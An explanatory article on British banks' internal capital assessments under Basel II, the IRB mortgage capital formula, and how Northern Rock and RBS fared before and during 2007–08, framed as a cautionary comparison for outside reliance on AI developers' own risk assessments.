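# Bank internal capital assessments before the 2008 crisis, and what they warn about AI developers' own risk assessments

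## What was a bank's internal capital assessment, and what did supervisors approve?

An internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) is a bank's written estimate of all its material risks and the capital it needs to cover them. Banks began writing ICAAPs under Basel II, the international capital rules published in 2004 by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors. Each bank's supervisor examined the ICAAP and formed its own view of how much capital the bank should have. Banks in the United Kingdom wrote their first ICAAPs in about 2007, the year the financial crisis began.

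Companies that build the most capable AI models now do their own assessments of the severe risks those models pose, and outsiders have to decide how far to rely on the results. Banking before 2008 is a well-documented case of a similar arrangement with a known outcome.

### Capital and cash

A bank borrows from many people for short periods and lends for long ones. The table shows an imaginary bank, in millions of pounds.

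| What the bank owns | £m | Where the money came from | £m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Retail deposits | 55 |
| Loans | 90 | Wholesale funding | 40 |
| | | Capital | 5 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

Wholesale funding is money the bank borrows from financial markets and institutions. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, including past profits the bank has kept, and the bank never has to pay it back. Supervisors and bankers speak of "holding" capital. Farag, Harland and Nixon call this misleading in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, because capital is a source of funding that the bank has already put into loans and other assets.

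Capital is different because it absorbs losses. If borrowers fail to repay £6m, the bank's assets fall to £94m while its debts stay at £95m, and it is insolvent. If the loss is only £4m, the shareholders lose most of their money but the depositors lose none. A bank can cover ordinary bad debts in advance through the interest it charges. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default breaks even by charging each a little over 5% interest. Capital is for losses beyond those the bank expected, which are much harder to estimate.

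Leverage is the ratio of assets to capital, here 20 to 1. At that ratio, a 5% fall in asset values uses up all the bank's capital, and at higher leverage a smaller fall does the same.

A bank whose loans are all sound can also fail because it lacks the cash to pay its debts when they fall due, which is called liquidity risk. Suppose £20m of the wholesale funding falls due this month and the lenders decline to renew it. The bank has only £10m in cash and bonds, and its borrowers will repay over many years, so it cannot pay, although it still owns £5m more than it owes. If it raises the missing £10m by quickly selling loans at two-thirds of their value, it must sell £15m of loans, and the £5m loss wipes out its capital. A shortage of capital can also cause a shortage of cash, because lenders who suspect it are the first to withdraw. More capital makes a run less likely, but it does not give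 the bank cash to repay lenders if a run happens.

### From Basel I to the three pillars

The first Basel accord, of July 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted it, according to the Basel Committee's history. A bank multiplies the value of each asset by a percentage, called a risk weight, before applying the 8% requirement. Basel I had only a few risk weights, including 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. If the imaginary bank's £90m of loans were all mortgages, it would need 8% of £45m, or £3.6m, so its £5m of capital would be enough. If they were all company loans, it would need £7.2m.

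The weight for a company loan was the same whether the company was highly creditworthy or close to default. In the Bank of England's *Bank capital standards* (2001), Patricia Jackson compared the flat 8% requirement with modelled losses on portfolios of 500 equal loans. The model estimated the loss that a bank would exceed in only three years out of a thousand. This was 0.13% of the portfolio for loans rated AAA, the top grade, 2.95% for BBB loans, of middling quality, and 24.01% for very weak CCC loans. By these estimates, 8% was far too much capital for a good loan and far too little for a bad one, so a bank had reason to sell its safest loans and keep the others. Jackson thought this was probably one cause of the American boom in securitisation, the packaging of loans for sale to investors. By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had about $200 billion of such deals outstanding,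 excluding mortgages, equal to more than a quarter of their loans.

The remedy was to tie capital more closely to the risk of each loan, and banks wanted to use their own credit models to do this. The Committee refused to allow it. Researchers at the Bank of England, among others, had tested such models and found that losses exceeded the estimates far more often than they would have if the models had measured risk accurately. Under the compromise, banks would estimate how risky their borrowers were, and the Committee would supply the formula that turned those estimates into capital requirements.

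Basel II has three pillars. Pillar 1 sets a calculated minimum capital requirement for credit risk, market risk (losses from changes in market prices) and operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud and system failures). For credit risk, a bank could use standard weights or, with its supervisor's permission, the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which relies on the bank's own estimates of default and loss. Pillar 2 consists of the bank's wider assessment of its risks, the ICAAP, and the supervisor's review of it. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their risks and capital so that investors and lenders can judge for themselves.

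None of this raised the minimum, which stayed at 8% of risk-weighted assets, and much of that did not have to be shareholders' money. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), an inquiry by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the UK's bank supervisor until 2013, calculated that the rules effectively required only 2% in the best-quality form, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) ended 2007 with a published capital ratio of 11.2%, well above the minimum. But its leverage, which the inquiry measured as the ratio of assets to the better grades of capital alone, had risen from 25 at the end of 2004 to 42. At 42, a loss of about 2.4% of its assets would have equalled all of that capital.

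### The bank writes, the supervisor answers

Pillar 2 covered what the Pillar 1 calculations left out. The Basel Committee's *The Second Pillar*, the part of the Basel II text on supervisory review, names risks that Pillar 1 captures only partly, such as a concentration of loans in one industry; risks that it ignores, such as the effect of interest rate changes on ordinary lending; and outside factors such as the business cycle. Compliance Monitor's *SREP Prep* reported that Keith Pooley, who managed the FSA's Pillar 2 team, told a conference that Pillar 2 had become "very much of a too difficult dustbin".

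The Committee laid down four principles, and it still lists four in its current framework:

1. A bank should have a process for judging whether its capital as a whole suits its risks, and a strategy for keeping it at that level.
2. Supervisors should evaluate the bank's assessment and strategy, and act if the result does not satisfy them.
3. Supervisors should expect banks to run above the Pillar 1 minimum, and should have the power to make them do so.
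4. Supervisors should step in early, before capital drops below what the bank's risks require, and demand quick repair if it does.

The bank must first assess its own capital, and the supervisor works from that assessment. The Committee wanted supervisors to focus on the quality of a bank's risk management and controls without becoming its managers. It also wanted them to review each bank's analysis in detail, because errors in method or assumptions could substantially change the resulting capital figure.

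This part of Basel II covers liquidity in one short paragraph. It required banks to have adequate systems for measuring and controlling liquidity risk, and to consider whether their capital was adequate given their liquidity. Basel II set no minimum holding of cash or easily sold assets. Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, wrote in his foreword to the FSA inquiry that the first global numerical rules on liquidity came with Basel III, after the crisis. A bank can fail by running out of capital or by running out of cash, and under Basel II it could put a great deal of work into Pillar 2 and produce a figure that covered only the first risk.

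In the UK the sequence began with the ICAAP, for which the bank's board was responsible. The rules in the PRA Rulebook's *BIPRU 2 Capital* (2007), which date from the FSA's time, required a bank to regularly assess the amount and type of capital it considered adequate, identify the main threats to its ability to pay its debts as they fell due, run stress tests and record all of this in writing. A stress test is a calculation of how a chosen bad scenario would affect the bank's capital or cash.

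The detail expected in the assessment depended on the bank's size and complexity. A simple firm could list its largest losses of the past three to five years, consider whether they might recur, and work out what its main risks would cost if they materialised. A moderately complex firm was also expected to project its business several years ahead, in good and bad conditions, and to consider that its own analysis might be wrong. The largest banks were likely to use an economic capital model, which combines estimates for separate risks into one total. The FSA warned in its guidance that these models are designed to find the amount of capital that gives the best return to the firm's stakeholders for a chosen level of risk, which may differ from the amount regulation requires. The bank had to explain any difference.

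In the supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP) that followed, FSA specialists and the bank's regular supervisors examined the ICAAP and compared the bank with its peers. The FSA then issued individual capital guidance (ICG), the amount of capital it believed the bank should hold. That amount also reflected the FSA's opinion of the bank's governance, according to Compliance Monitor's *Pillar 2 assessment approach set down*. British supervisors had already been setting individual ratios for banks under Basel I, but using the ICAAP as the starting point was new to both the FSA and the banks.

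Guidance had less force than the Pillar 1 minimum. A bank that fell below its ICG, or expected to, was to tell the FSA as soon as practicable and explain either how it would restore its capital or why the guidance should change. In April 2008 RBS reported a provisional capital ratio of 9.01% against guidance of 9.10%. The FSA concluded that the bank still met the conditions of its authorisation because it appeared to be above the 8% minimum and planned to raise new capital. RBS later recalculated and maintained that it had never fallen below the guidance.

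### Approving a model and reviewing an assessment

Under Basel II, supervisory approval belonged to Pillar 1. The FSA gave a bank permission, in the form of a waiver, to use the IRB approach. It did not approve ICAAPs in that sense, but reviewed them and could respond with a higher capital figure than the bank had proposed. Approval under Basel II therefore did not mean that the supervisor endorsed the bank's assessment of its own risks.

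| | Model approval (Pillar 1) | ICAAP review (Pillar 2) |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank submits | An application to use its own estimates of default and loss | Its assessment of all material risks and the capital they need |
| What the supervisor asks | Do these models meet the standards in the rules? | Is this enough capital for this bank? |
| What comes out | A waiver, often with conditions, or a refusal | Individual capital guidance |

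*Basel 2* (Brough, 2007), a presentation by an FSA model specialist, describes an approval process that took about a year: an application, an agreed plan, a review of the firm, a committee decision, the waiver, and finally first use. By late August 2007 the FSA had received 27 applications for credit risk models. One condition of approval was the "use test", which required a bank to run its business using the same estimates it used to calculate regulatory capital. A bank that used the estimates only for regulatory capital would have had a strong incentive to make them low.

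In 2007 the FSA approved RBS's IRB models but found its first ICAAP too weak to base guidance on. RBS had applied for IRB approval at the end of 2006, after a series of visits by FSA specialists, and an FSA committee approved the models in May and June 2007. The approval carried conditions, as did those of its main competitors. RBS had submitted the ICAAP early in 2007, and the supervisors objected mainly to its confidence level, the share of possible outcomes that capital should cover. RBS had chosen 96%, at which losses exceed capital once in 25 years if the model is right. Other British banks almost always chose between 99.5% and 99.9%, and at 99.9% losses exceed capital once in a thousand years. When RBS reran the calculation at 99.9%, its estimate of the capital it needed on top of Pillar 1 rose from £4 billion to £7.1 billion. In September the FSA issued interim guidance that was higher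 than RBS's own estimate but lower than the 99.9% calculation implied.

The two procedures were connected. Under the Basel text, supervisory review includes checking that banks still meet the conditions for using their own models, and the FSA used Pillar 2 to judge whether a bank could raise the extra capital that a stress test of those models called for. Concerns could therefore be passed from one procedure to the other. During RBS's model approval, FSA staff had concerns about the bank's stress testing and left them for Pillar 2. Final guidance for RBS was due within six months of September 2007, but the FSA was busy with the bank's immediate need for capital and did not complete it in time.

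Supervisors likewise approved the models of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, in June 2007, eleven weeks before it needed emergency support.

### When the rules arrived

The European Union put Basel II into law through its Capital Requirements Directive, which applied from 1 January 2007 in the UK and the other member states. Transitional provisions let banks keep using the old capital rules for a year. By Brough's count, only four firms in the UK were calculating capital under Basel II by the end of August 2007, and RBS switched on 1 January 2008. In the second half of 2007, a number of firms were still struggling to understand what an ICAAP should contain, according to Mondaq's *Need a hand with your ICAAP* (2007). The wholesale funding markets had already seized up by then.

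US agencies published their rule for the advanced approaches later still, on 7 December 2007. It took effect the following April, for the largest banks only. Their guidance on Pillar 2, the Federal Register's *Supervisory Guidance* (2008), followed on 31 July 2008, about six weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. US commercial banks therefore went through the crisis under Basel I capital requirements, while the big investment banks measured their risks under a separate, voluntary scheme.

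## How did a bank's own estimates become a capital requirement?

A bank using the IRB approach put its own estimates into the Basel Committee's formula. The bank could not change the formula, so the supervisor's approval covered the estimates and the systems that produced them.

### Three estimates

A bank sorted its mortgages into pools of similar loans and made three estimates for each pool.

The probability of default (PD) is the share of borrowers who would default within a year in average conditions. Under Basel II, a borrower was in default when a payment was more than 90 days late, or sooner if the bank thought the borrower was unlikely to pay in full. Supervisors could extend the 90 days to as many as 180 for retail loans.

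Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover after a default. Suppose a borrower owes £100,000 and defaults. The bank repossesses the house and sells it for £90,000, spending £5,000 on the repossession and sale. It loses £15,000, so the LGD is 15%.

Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower owes at the time. For an ordinary mortgage this is close to the current balance.

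Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. A £100,000 mortgage with a PD of 0.7% and an LGD of 15% has an expected loss of £105 a year. The bank should cover this from the interest it charges and from provisions, which are money it sets aside for bad debts.

A bank could choose a simpler version of the IRB approach for its loans to companies, and the rules then supplied the LGD. For mortgages and other retail loans, it had to estimate all three numbers itself.

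### From an average year to a very bad one

A bank fails when far more borrowers than usual default in the same year. The formula therefore starts from the bank's average PD and calculates the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.

*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) explains the method. It builds on a model Robert Merton published in 1974, in which a borrower defaults if its assets fall below what it owes. Oldrich Vasicek extended the model to a portfolio of loans. In the version the Committee adopted, the value of each borrower's assets depends partly on one factor common to all borrowers, roughly the state of the economy, and partly on factors specific to that borrower. In a large pool of small loans, the borrower-specific effects average out, so only the common factor changes the pool's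 losses.

The mortgage formula appears in *Part 2* of the Basel II text (2006 edition), which sets out Pillar 1. Slightly rearranged, it is:

**K = LGD × N[ (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ] − PD × LGD**

**Risk-weighted assets = K × 12.5 × EAD**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | Capital requirement, as a share of the exposure |
| PD, LGD, EAD | The bank's three estimates |
| R | Correlation: how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. Fixed at 0.15 for mortgages |
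| N(x) | The probability that a standard normal variable (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is at or below x |
| G(z) | The reverse of N: the value of x for which N(x) = z |
| 0.999 | The confidence level |
| 12.5 | 1 divided by 8%, which turns a capital requirement into risk-weighted assets |

In the formula, G(PD) is the point at which a borrower defaults. With a PD of 0.7% it is −2.46, so the borrower defaults only if its fortunes fall 2.46 standard deviations below average. The term √R × G(0.999) represents a one-in-a-thousand economic slump, which pushes every borrower towards that point. Dividing by √(1 − R) adjusts for the luck particular to each borrower. N then converts the result into a default rate, and multiplying by LGD gives the loss in that slump. Finally, the formula subtracts the expected loss, which the bank should already have covered.

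The capital requirement depends heavily on R. If R were zero, a large pool would have the same default rate every year and the formula would require no capital. The Committee set R at 0.15 for mortgages and 0.04 for revolving retail credit such as credit cards. For a pool with a PD of 0.7%, the default rate in the very bad year is 8.6% if R is 0.15 and 3.0% if R is 0.04.

The Committee worked backwards to these values. It took capital figures from large international banks' own models and supervisors' historical records of losses, then looked for the correlations that would have produced them. The results fit on average but not exactly for any particular bank. So even the part of the calculation that banks could not change was based partly on their earlier estimates of their own risk.

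The Basel Committee acknowledged that a confidence level of 99.9% might seem rather high and gave two reasons for choosing it. Some of what banks could count as capital, such as certain long-term debt, absorbs losses less well than shareholders' money. The committee also wanted to leave room for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model itself, including its assumption that the risks follow a bell curve. Lowering the level to 96%, which RBS chose for its first ICAAP, reduces the default rate in the same calculation from 8.6% to 2.7%.

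The formula raises PD to reflect the bad year but uses LGD as the bank reports it. The Committee had considered a similar adjustment for LGD but decided that banks' methods were still changing too quickly for a single rule. It instead told banks to report an LGD that reflected an economic downturn, so each bank had to judge for itself how far house prices might fall in a crisis.

### A £100,000 mortgage

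The table applies the formula to a mortgage with an LGD of 15%, first with a PD of 0.7% and then with a PD of 1.4%.

| | PD 0.7% | PD 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 8.58% | 13.89% |
| Loss in that year (default rate × LGD) | 1.29% | 2.08% |
| Less expected loss (PD × LGD) | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| Capital requirement, K | 1.18% | 1.87% |
| Risk weight (K × 12.5) | 14.8% | 23.4% |
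| Capital on £100,000 | £1,182 | £1,874 |

These figures leave out a final multiplier of 1.06, which the Committee applied to IRB credit risk to keep total capital in the banking system at about its previous level. Including it would raise the first risk weight to 15.7%.

Under Basel I the same mortgage had a weight of 50% and needed £4,000 of capital. At a weight of 15% it needs £1,200, which is 70% less. A bank that owned only such mortgages could meet the 8% minimum with capital of 1.2% of its assets, which is leverage of about 83 to 1. The FSA's inquiry into RBS observed that neither Basel accord had a backstop limit on leverage, and that the rules allowed extremely high leverage.

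Doubling the PD raises the requirement by 59%, while doubling the LGD doubles it, because the requirement is proportional to LGD. If the true LGD in a housing slump were 30%, a bank that had estimated 15% would have half the capital the formula was meant to require, even if its PD were correct.

The flat 50% weight on mortgages had the same fault as the flat weight on company loans, since it applied whether the borrower had put down a large deposit or none. But the capital a bank saved on good mortgages now depended on numbers the bank itself supplied.

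### What a bank had to show

For retail loans, *Part 2* of the Basel text required at least five years of data, and more if relevant data existed. At least once a year, the bank had to compare the defaults it had predicted with those that occurred. If defaults kept exceeding its estimates, the bank had to raise the estimates. Where data were poor, it had to add a larger margin of caution to them. A unit independent of the lending staff had to run the rating system, and internal auditors had to review the system every year.

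Five years of data can miss a recession, and when Basel II began, supervisors could accept only two, with the minimum rising by a year in each of the next three years. Because house prices can have very long cycles, the Committee barred banks from using an LGD below 10% on mortgages during this transition. That floor was low enough that, combined with the minimum PD of 0.03%, it permitted a risk weight of about 0.9%, or £74 of capital on a £100,000 mortgage.

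The FSA-era rules in the PRA Rulebook's *BIPRU 4 The IRB approach* required a bank to have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before it received IRB permission. For the use test, the FSA looked in particular at whether the estimates influenced loan decisions, lending limits, risk reports and provisions. It also considered their role in acquisitions and performance-related pay.

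Under the FSA's guidance, a bank could pass the test even if its estimates were not the main influence on every decision. A bank that approved mortgages with a quite different scorecard might still pass, for example by showing that its IRB estimates had led it to change the scorecard's cut-off. The test also could not establish that the estimates were right. A bank that sincerely underestimated its risks would pass, and would then charge too little for its loans and hold too little capital against them. The European Union nevertheless kept the requirement after the crisis, in *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013).

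### Estimating default rates without a recession

Brough's FSA presentation of 29 August 2007 shows that mortgage lenders found it hard to produce a long-run probability of default (PD). The rules required banks to average the yearly default rates for each grade of borrower over a representative mix of good and bad years. In Brough's example, a grade with default rates of 1.0%, 1.5%, 2.3% and 1.8% in successive years has a PD of about 1.7%. The bank then had to adjust the average if it had any reason to expect future default rates to differ.

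Retail lenders had traditionally judged risk from recent data, and some had not stored older records in a form that let them calculate default rates by grade. The last British recession was more than 15 years earlier, and retail lending had changed so much since then that its figures might not apply even where a bank still had them. According to Brough, firms filled the gap with "reasoned analysis and conservatism".

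Some banks tried a shortcut, multiplying all their recent estimates by a single number known as a scalar. If a bank's recent default rate was 2% but its average since the early 1990s was 6%, the scalar would be three. Brough gave this as a typical example of a method that did not comply with the rules. The portfolio's PD would always come out at 6%, even if the bank had begun lending to much riskier borrowers.

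The FSA was willing in principle to accept a more careful version, in which the scalar changed with the economic cycle. To do this properly, a bank had to separate defaults caused by a weaker economy from defaults caused by looser lending, which retail firms were finding extremely difficult. Under the FSA's latest proposal, a bank could start using the method before it had solved this problem, if it had a credible plan to solve it by the end of 2009. Until then, its PDs could not fall below those from its underlying models. The FSA also doubted that banks would keep up the necessary internal reviews, since the results seemed likely to affect their capital requirements but not their daily business.

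The design of a bank's rating system also determined how its capital requirement changed in a recession. In a "point-in-time" system, a downturn moves borrowers into worse grades, so the requirement rises when new capital is hardest to raise. In a "through-the-cycle" system, borrowers keep their grades and the requirement barely changes. Most banks' systems combined the two approaches.

The stress test was supposed to reveal this effect in advance. The Basel text asked banks to consider at least a mild recession, such as two consecutive quarters of zero growth, and said that the aim was not to make them consider the worst case. The FSA wanted a scenario expected once in 25 years. The bank had to estimate the PD, LGD and EAD its systems would produce in that scenario. Brough pointed out that a bank with a through-the-cycle system might find that it needed no extra capital, so the FSA made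 banks that used scalars run a second test on their underlying default rates. Brough also asked whether a bank would still use the same downturn LGD once house prices had dropped by 10%.

### The floors that delayed the fall in capital

A bank with approved models could not move straight to the lower requirement. *Part 2* set a transitional floor based on what the bank would have needed under Basel I. For a bank using the IRB approach for retail loans, the floor was 95% of the Basel I amount in 2007, 90% in 2008 and 80% in 2009. If the new calculation gave a total below the floor, the bank had to add the difference.

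For a bank that owned only £100,000 mortgages, Basel I required £4,000 of capital per loan, while the formula, at a 15% weight, required about £1,200. The floor, which applied to the whole bank, kept the requirement at roughly £3,800 per loan in 2007, £3,600 in 2008 and £3,200 in 2009. The Committee was prepared to keep floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged.

When funding markets seized up in August 2007, even a newly approved bank's minimum requirement was still close to its Basel I level. But banks and investors could already plan for the lower requirement. Before Northern Rock was approved, the credit rating agency DBRS expected the bank to get "some additional capital relief" from a lower weight on its mortgages.

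### What the formula leaves out

The Basel Committee designed the formula so that the capital required for a loan depended only on that loan. A mortgage needed the same capital in a bank that lent all over the world as in one that lent only to British homebuyers. The Committee thought that basing the calculation on each bank's actual mix of loans would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. It calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left the others to deal with their concentrations under Pillar 2.

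The formula does not account for how the bank funds its loans. Two banks with identical mortgages have the same PDs, LGDs and exposures, so they have the same capital requirement, even if one is funded by ten-year bonds and the other by loans it must renew every week. The formula for company loans includes a maturity term, but this is the time until the borrower must repay the bank, not the time until the bank must repay its own lenders. The mortgage formula has no maturity term.

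The formula also has no input for whether markets remain open. It counts a loss when a borrower defaults, and LGD measures the share of the loan the bank then fails to recover. A bank that cannot renew its funding may have to sell mortgages even if every borrower is paying on time. If it sells a £100,000 mortgage for £95,000, it loses £5,000, more than four times the £1,182 of capital in the worked example. More accurate estimates of PD or LGD would not capture this loss, because no borrower has defaulted.

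The Basel text listed "liquidity conditions" among the scenarios a bank might use in its wider stress tests, but the aim was to find how they would affect its credit exposures. The UK had a separate liquidity regime for major retail banks, introduced in 1996, which required them to hold enough easily sold assets to get through the first week of a crisis without new wholesale funding. The FSA said the week was meant to give the authorities time to look for an orderly solution.

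When the Bank of England announced emergency support for Northern Rock in September 2007, the FSA judged that the bank was solvent, had more capital than the rules required and owned a good-quality loan book.

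## Why did Northern Rock run out of cash weeks after its models were approved?

Northern Rock made long-term loans to homebuyers and borrowed most of the money from financial markets. When those markets stopped lending in August 2007, it could not replace the funding that fell due, although its customers were still paying their mortgages and its capital was above the minimum.

### A mortgage lender that lived on market funding

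Northern Rock began as a building society, a savings and mortgage institution owned by its savers and borrowers. Building societies fund themselves mainly from savings, and regulations barred them from the heavy wholesale borrowing that Northern Rock later took on. On 1 October 1997 Northern Rock became a bank with shareholders, and those limits no longer applied.

Northern Rock's assets grew from £15.8 billion at the end of 1997 to £101.0 billion at the end of 2006, or about 23% a year. Its lending stayed conventional. Residential mortgages made up £86.8 billion of the 2006 total, the bank made virtually no subprime loans, and by its own account the share of its borrowers behind on their payments was less than half that of the average lender. There was some reason to doubt the loans, since about a third were less than two years old and about a quarter of the lending was to first-time buyers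 and others with small deposits. But nothing had gone visibly wrong with the loans by the summer of 2007.

Retail savings could not keep up with growth on this scale. They fell from 62.7% of the bank's funding in 1997 to 22.4% in 2006, and the bank raised most of the rest in financial markets.

| Source of funding, end of 2006 | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Securitised notes | 40% |
| Other wholesale borrowing | 24% |
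| Retail deposits | 22% |
| Covered bonds | 6% |
| Other liabilities and capital | 8% |

The securitised notes came from a programme called Granite. Northern Rock transferred mortgages to a trust, and a separate company sold notes to investors, whose interest and repayments came from the homebuyers' mortgage payments. Covered bonds were the bank's own debt, backed by a pool of mortgages, so investors had a claim on both the bank and the pool. The other wholesale borrowing was mostly unsecured and ran for shorter periods. Adam Applegarth, the chief executive, told MPs that about half of the bank's wholesale borrowing was for less than a year.

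Even the Granite notes needed regular replacement. They had a range of repayment dates, some quite early, and the bank often had to repay investors faster than the mortgages behind the notes were paid off. By the end of 2007 it had issued £71.7 billion of notes, and £47.9 billion was still outstanding. It had repaid the other £24 billion or so largely by selling new notes. To save on costs, it sold them in a few large batches each year, so it needed the market to be open on particular dates, including 17 September 2007.

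Other British banks were also relying more on wholesale funding, but none of the large ones relied on it as much as Northern Rock. According to the European Commission's *Restructuring aid to Northern Rock* (2008), wholesale sources provided about 50% of funding at the average UK bank, 66% at Northern Rock in 2006 and more than 70% there by mid-2007. Mayes and Wood point out in *Lessons from the Northern Rock* that the bank's managers had announced this strategy publicly.

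### June and July 2007: approval and a higher dividend

In April 2007 the Bank of England warned that banks' growing use of wholesale funding could become a risk if markets became less liquid. Matt Ridley, Northern Rock's chairman, later told MPs that such warnings had influenced the board, and Applegarth claimed that the bank had slowed its lending after seeing trouble in the American subprime market. Northern Rock also tried to broaden its retail funding and sell some of its commercial loans. But its net lending (new loans minus repayments) was £10.7 billion in the first half of 2007, or 18.9% of all net mortgage lending in the UK, compared with its traditional share of about 8%.

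On 29 June the FSA told Northern Rock that it had approved the bank's application to use the IRB approach. Applegarth said the process had taken two and a half years. The bank had gone through several stress tests and had shown that it used its experience of arrears and repossessions to adjust its scorecards for new borrowers. The approval cut the risk weight on its residential mortgages from 50% to 15%.

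On 25 July the bank announced a 30.3% increase in its interim dividend. It said the approval, together with some asset sales, would give it more capital than the rules required over the next three to four years. It also planned to buy back shares, The Irish Times reported in *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*. Dividends and buy-backs reduce a bank's capital because they return money to shareholders. The transitional floors would delay most of the expected surplus until later years, but the board was already planning how to distribute it.

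By the day of the announcement, Northern Rock's share price had already fallen by almost a third since the start of the year, leaving the company with a market value of £3.4 billion. Rising interest rates had increased its funding costs, and the bank repeated a warning that its profits would grow more slowly.

### Twenty scenarios

The FSA reviewed Northern Rock's stress tests in May 2007 as part of its work on the application. In July, after approving the models, it concluded that it was "not comfortable" with the scenarios. The two decisions were compatible because the IRB formula did not include funding, so a bank could meet the standards for approval and still have poor plans for a shortage of cash.

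The FSA and Northern Rock later gave MPs different accounts of what the FSA had asked for. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said it had been "very unhappy" with the scenarios and had asked for further tests, including separate liquidity tests. It wanted the bank to think more about an event that suddenly made cash flow out faster. Applegarth remembered the request as "primarily to do with credit", and gave a 40% fall in house prices as an example.

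Each account favoured the man who gave it. If the FSA had asked about liquidity, the bank had ignored or misunderstood a warning about the risk that brought it down. If the FSA had asked mainly about credit, it had missed that risk too. Or the FSA may have asked for both kinds of test, and the bank may have concentrated on the kind it knew better. In any case, the request came less than six weeks before markets closed. A new stress test in July could have revealed the danger, but the bank would still have had to raise tens of billions of pounds of longer-term funding, or shrink, before then.

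Sir Derek Wanless, a non-executive director, defended the tests as sufficient for their time. He told MPs that the board had signed off 20 scenarios, 15 of which involved liquidity risk, and that two of those included particular problems with securitisation. But the bank had not tested the closure of all its funding markets together for a long period. In The Independent's *Rock chiefs say they were victims of circumstance*, Applegarth calls a sudden global freeze "the event deemed implausible".

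The directors had two reasons for thinking it implausible. First, liquidity had fallen sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only for a few days, and Ridley said that the bank had coped very well. Second, the board expected that if investors became more cautious, they would prefer safe British mortgages to American subprime loans, which would leave Northern Rock better placed than its competitors.

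Northern Rock also relied on having many sources of money. In 2006 it borrowed in the United States, Europe and Asia, and launched a debt programme in Australia. Borrowing from many markets protects a bank if one of them closes, but much less if they all close for the same reason. The Basel formula for mortgages assumes that borrowers' fortunes partly move together, but the bank's funding plan made no comparable allowance for its lenders.

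This confidence affected what the bank was willing to pay for insurance. Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, had paid other banks for years to promise it credit on demand, and in August 2007 it drew $11.5 billion under those agreements. Northern Rock had much less of this cover relative to its debts. Applegarth said this was because Northern Rock's funding was more diversified than Countrywide's.

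It is debatable whether the board could reasonably have been expected to test for a complete shutdown of the bank's markets. Willem Buiter, an economist who was otherwise critical of the FSA, told MPs that these markets had never all closed at once before, and that only an "ultra stress test" would have captured such an event. According to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*, Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, said it had been "nearly impossible" to predict the consequences of the credit crunch, though he conceded a gap in the FSA's stress tests.

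Prediction was not really necessary, however. Alistair Darling, the finance minister, suggested that the FSA should have asked the bank for its fallback plan and insisted on action when it had none. To answer that question, a bank needs only to list the debts falling due each week and the assets it could turn into cash, without knowing why its funding might stop or how likely that is. This was an obvious calculation for a bank that took more than 70% of its funding from markets.

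In January 2008, the *Fifth Report* of the MPs' Treasury Select Committee called Northern Rock's directors "the principal authors" of the bank's difficulties and described its business model as reckless because it depended too heavily on wholesale funding. The report also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty to ensure that the bank did not endanger the financial system. In The Irish Times' *Rock report prompts reform calls*, John McFall, the committee's chair, describes the failure as primarily the directors', though also the regulator's.

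### What is known about its ICAAP

The evidence about the 20 scenarios comes from testimony to MPs, and the stress tests that the FSA reviewed in May were part of the model approval. Neither shows what was in the bank's ICAAP, which is not public. The ICAAP may have included some of the same scenarios, since it had to contain stress tests, but the testimony does not establish this.

The public record includes Northern Rock's forecast of surplus capital and the FSA's statement on 14 September that the bank exceeded its regulatory capital requirement. Neither gives the details that would matter most in judging the ICAAP: how much capital the bank thought it needed for all its risks, what confidence level it chose, how it treated a loss of funding, and what capital guidance the FSA gave in reply. For RBS, the later official inquiry disclosed the 96% confidence level and the disagreement that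 followed. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008), the FSA first published only a summary of an internal audit of its supervision of Northern Rock, and the longer version was delayed, apparently so that the FSA could remove commercially sensitive details.

Northern Rock is therefore good evidence that a bank could win approval for its credit models while its liquidity planning was weak. It is weaker evidence about ICAAPs, because a reader cannot tell whether the bank's ICAAP overlooked the funding risk, mentioned it but judged it small, or described it well without influencing the board.

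### Five weeks from the freeze to the queues

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas closed three investment funds that held American subprime assets, and short-term lending between financial institutions almost stopped. Northern Rock owned almost no such assets, but it borrowed from the same lenders. Ridley and Applegarth discussed the problem on Friday 10 August. On Monday 13 August the bank told the FSA that it would be in difficulty if the freeze continued, and from then on the bank and the FSA spoke by telephone twice a day. The Bank of England learned of the problem on 14 August.

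Northern Rock had an emergency reserve. The sterling stock rule, the UK's liquidity regime for major retail banks, required it to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the first week of a crisis. A bank with net outflows of £1 billion a week could survive the first week with £1 billion of these assets, but would need £5 billion to survive a five-week freeze. The FSA later acknowledged that the rule worked for a sudden shock but much less well for a long one.

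The authorities were meant to find a solution within that week, but after five weeks they still had not found one. Northern Rock tried to borrow in the markets and to sell its mortgages through securitisation, and from 16 August it looked for a buyer. One large high-street bank showed interest for two or three days, but it wanted to borrow about £30 billion from the Bank of England for two years at ordinary commercial rates. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, advised against the loan. He had received legal advice that it would count as state aid under European law, and he thought the authorities would have to offer the same terms to any other bidder. Darling agreed, and no firm offer followed.

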